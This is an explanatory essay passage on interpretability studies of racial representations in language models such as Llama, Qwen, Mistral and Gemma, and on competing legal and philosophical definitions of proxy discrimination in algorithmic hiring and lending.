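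For the intervention, the researchers gave the models notes with indirect cues and asked for the patient's race. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake less often, while Mistral's usual mistake was to classify White patients as Black. The researchers then set the neurons for the wrong group to strongly negative values. Doing this to neurons found from direct mentions corrected all of Qwen's misclassified cases, three quarters of Mistral's and about 80 per cent of Llama's. Neurons found from indirect cues had less effect.

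Other figures in the study suggest that these neurons did not cause the errors. The neurons identified from direct mentions of Asian patients were about as active in Qwen when it correctly answered "White" (6.04 on average) as when it wrongly answered "Asian" (5.85). In Llama, the corresponding neurons had negative activations on average before any intervention, so they were already making "Asian" less likely. The researchers had selected neurons that make the word "Asian" more likely, and forcing such neurons far below zero will tend to suppress that word whatever caused the mistake. Being able to control the answer through these neurons therefore doesn't show that the model used them to reach it.

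The task also asks for the patient's race, so a model has to use racial categories to answer. The experiment can't show whether the same neurons affect a decision for which race is irrelevant. Hu and colleagues distinguish between having information about race, which they don't regard as a problem, and applying it where it doesn't belong.

They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025) as evidence that, in realistic settings, interventions on internal states can improve fairness more robustly than further training. Karvonen and Marks removed directions for race and gender from language models. This finding is useful to a firm that wants fairer decisions, whatever the directions represent. But it doesn't show whether the model represented race, because removing a direction for race also removes any proxies that lie along it.

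### What makes a feature a proxy

If a hiring model responds only to features of names, does it use race? Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares proposed definitions of proxy discrimination and finds that none is clearly correct. The term covers several related concerns about how a proxy, an attribute and a decision are connected.

Under the simplest definition, a feature is a proxy for race if it helps to predict race, and a model discriminates by proxy if changing that feature alone can change a decision. Almost any feature can qualify. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but Tschantz thinks it odd to call the test a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia.

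Another definition, from Kilbertus and colleagues, requires that the attribute affects the feature and that the feature may affect the decision. This excludes some features that most people would call proxies. Suppose an employer wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and low medical costs, but neither of these causes the other.

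The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has a historical version of the causal account. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, explains that for Johnson a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against a group, even if it doesn't correlate with membership of that group today.

Prince and Schwarcz instead call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it tracks the attribute. In their example, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. If the insurer knew everyone's genes, knowing who belonged to the group would not improve its predictions of their claims, so membership is a proxy for genes.

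Hellman objects that this account does not cover a lender's use of postcodes. A postcode also reflects income and wealth, so it would still help predict who repays a loan even if the lender knew everyone's race. Johnson's account covers postcodes but probably not the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's support even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

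Hellman finds in American constitutional law a narrower view, that a feature is a proxy only if somebody chose it to select for or against a group. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs. Almost 98 per cent of veterans were men, but the Court did not treat the law as sex discrimination, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women.

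### The evidence each definition calls for

An auditor who examines a model's internal states would need different results under each definition.

| What makes the feature a proxy | Relevant evidence | Irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the attribute and influences the decision | A probe reads the attribute from a state, and swapping that state changes decisions | Whether the state stands for the attribute or only for the feature |
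| It lies on a causal route from the attribute to the decision | Patching shows that the feature affects the decision | Whether a probe can read the attribute |
| It is useful because it tracks the attribute | A model retrained with the attribute as an input relies less on the feature | Whether a probe can read the attribute from the original model |
| Somebody chose it to select a group | What the developers intended | Any test of the network alone |

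If a proxy is defined by association and influence, it can be an internal state as well as an input. Tschantz notes that Datta and colleagues consider proxies that a model constructs from several inputs. Gemma's subspace would probably qualify, since it carries information from names that correlate with race, and swapping it changes decisions. The subspace wouldn't be disqualified because it failed to transfer or because it might carry only features of names.

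Under the causal definitions, patching can test only the last step of the route, because the earlier steps happen in society, as in the loan example. On Johnson's account, a proxy needn't correlate with race today, so even a probe that correctly found no information about race would not rule out that the model uses a proxy for race.

Examining a finished network can't show why a feature was useful during training. An interchange intervention may show that the network relies on postcodes, but not whether they were useful because they carry information about race or about income. An auditor can train one model with race as an input and another without it, then compare how much each relies on postcodes. If reliance falls when race is available, the postcode was probably a proxy for race.

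Tschantz warns that this comparison can mislead. Suppose two features predict the outcome equally well because they always have the same value. Ridge regression, a common statistical method that keeps weights small, gives each a weight of 0.5 if both are available, but a weight of 1 if only one is. So either feature will look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor leaves out.

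If an auditor found that a trained network combined postcode, school and name into a single internal state, as in the earlier example, that would suggest that something the three have in common was useful during training. That common factor could be race, but it could also be wealth.

### Causes, reasons and social meaning

Hellman thinks people use the word "proxy" in several of these senses, and she sees no way to choose among the definitions as descriptions of usage. The more important question for her is when we should treat a decision based on the proxy as if it were based on the attribute. Her answer depends on what discrimination is and why some attributes deserve protection.

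She gives the example of Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring. Without realising it, he sees Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black, and he hires Jane instead. On one view, Jack discriminates because Jamal's race caused the decision, while on another he doesn't, because he didn't take race to be one of his reasons.

If discrimination requires acting for a reason, a machine-learning system almost never discriminates by proxy, because it has no reasons of its own. Hellman leaves open whether some algorithmic processes might be similar enough to acting for a reason. If any are, the difference between representing race and responding to features of names would matter a great deal. The best candidate for something like a reason would be a state that met Harding's three criteria for representing race, and neither study above has shown that a model has one.

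If it is enough for race to cause a decision, the auditor doesn't need to find a representation of race in the model. Race can affect a decision through a name, just as it affected Jack's decision through a perception he was unaware of. Hellman accepts this view but adds a condition about what the decision expresses. She thinks race and sex deserve protection because decisions based on them are likely to demean people.

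On her account, rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is equivalent to rejecting women, because people know what kind of college it is. Favouring applicants whose parents didn't go to college isn't equivalent to favouring a race, even if a university does it to admit more Black students. Postcodes are a harder case, and she decides it by whether people associate them with the history of lenders excluding neighbourhoods. These judgements depend on social facts that no experiment on a network could reveal.

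*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that nobody can define a racial proxy without making political and moral choices, and that courts have made these choices inconsistently. The Supreme Court struck down a rule that only descendants of Hawaii's inhabitants in 1778 could vote for a state agency's trustees, holding that ancestry was a proxy for race even though the two didn't coincide exactly. But Justice Thomas has argued that laws to help "freedmen" after the Civil War were race-neutral, because not all Black Americans had been slaves.

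The article also questions whether anyone can separate race from its proxies, since officials have long used features such as ancestry and birthplace to classify people by race. Hellman discusses Lily Hu's similar view that some features that correlate with being Black are part of what being Black is in a given society. If these views are right, the contrast between race and features of names is less sharp than it seems, and a model that responds to the social meaning of "Deandre" may already be responding to race. Gemma's subspace still wouldn't be a general representation of race, because it failed when the prompt stated the race explicitly.

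### Outcomes and remedies

Some legal scholars think the harm doesn't depend on how a model reaches its decisions. Tschantz cites Prince and Schwarcz as arguing that discrimination by proxy can produce the outcomes the law was meant to prevent. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher proposes measuring the mutual information between a decision and a protected attribute, and presuming discrimination above some threshold. He says that whether the decision-maker "used" the attribute is the wrong question.

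In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, so its decision carries about 0.278 bits of information about race. The 0.1-bit threshold he suggests as an illustration would flag this model without anyone having to identify the features it relied on.

The same threshold would miss LLaMA's hiring decisions. With four equally large groups and the acceptance rates in the table above, the decisions carry only about 0.056 bits of information about race. Yet LLaMA accepted White applicants at 60 per cent of the rate for Asian applicants, well below the four-fifths benchmark in American employment guidelines. Lawmakers could choose a lower threshold, but the example shows that a serious disparity can involve very little mutual information. Whatever the threshold, the measure depends only on decisions and group membership, so what happens inside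 the model cannot affect the result.

Other scholars care more about the process. Tschantz reports that Westreich and Grimmelmann don't want employers to do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. They would require an employer whose model produces a disparity to show that the model isn't merely using some factors as a proxy for race. Evidence from inside the model could help an employer show this or help a plaintiff dispute it.

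What an employer knows may matter too. Alexander and Cole, whom Tschantz also discusses, hesitate to condemn the use of a proxy when nobody realises that it works by tracking race. They think that once the decision-maker understands this, continuing to use the proxy is hard to distinguish from having chosen it because it tracks race. On this view, a firm that finds a state tracking race inside its hiring model and keeps using the model unchanged is in a worse moral position than before. But Westreich and Grimmelmann point out that employers would have a reason not to look if liability depended only on what they knew.

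People who judge a model by its outcomes may still need to look inside it to correct it. If a disparity depends on a single internal state, engineers may be able to edit that state without changing the rest of the model. If it depends on many separate features, they may have to change the inputs or retrain the model. They also need to test any edit on the model's decisions, because race averaging reversed LLaMA's hiring bias and made it larger.
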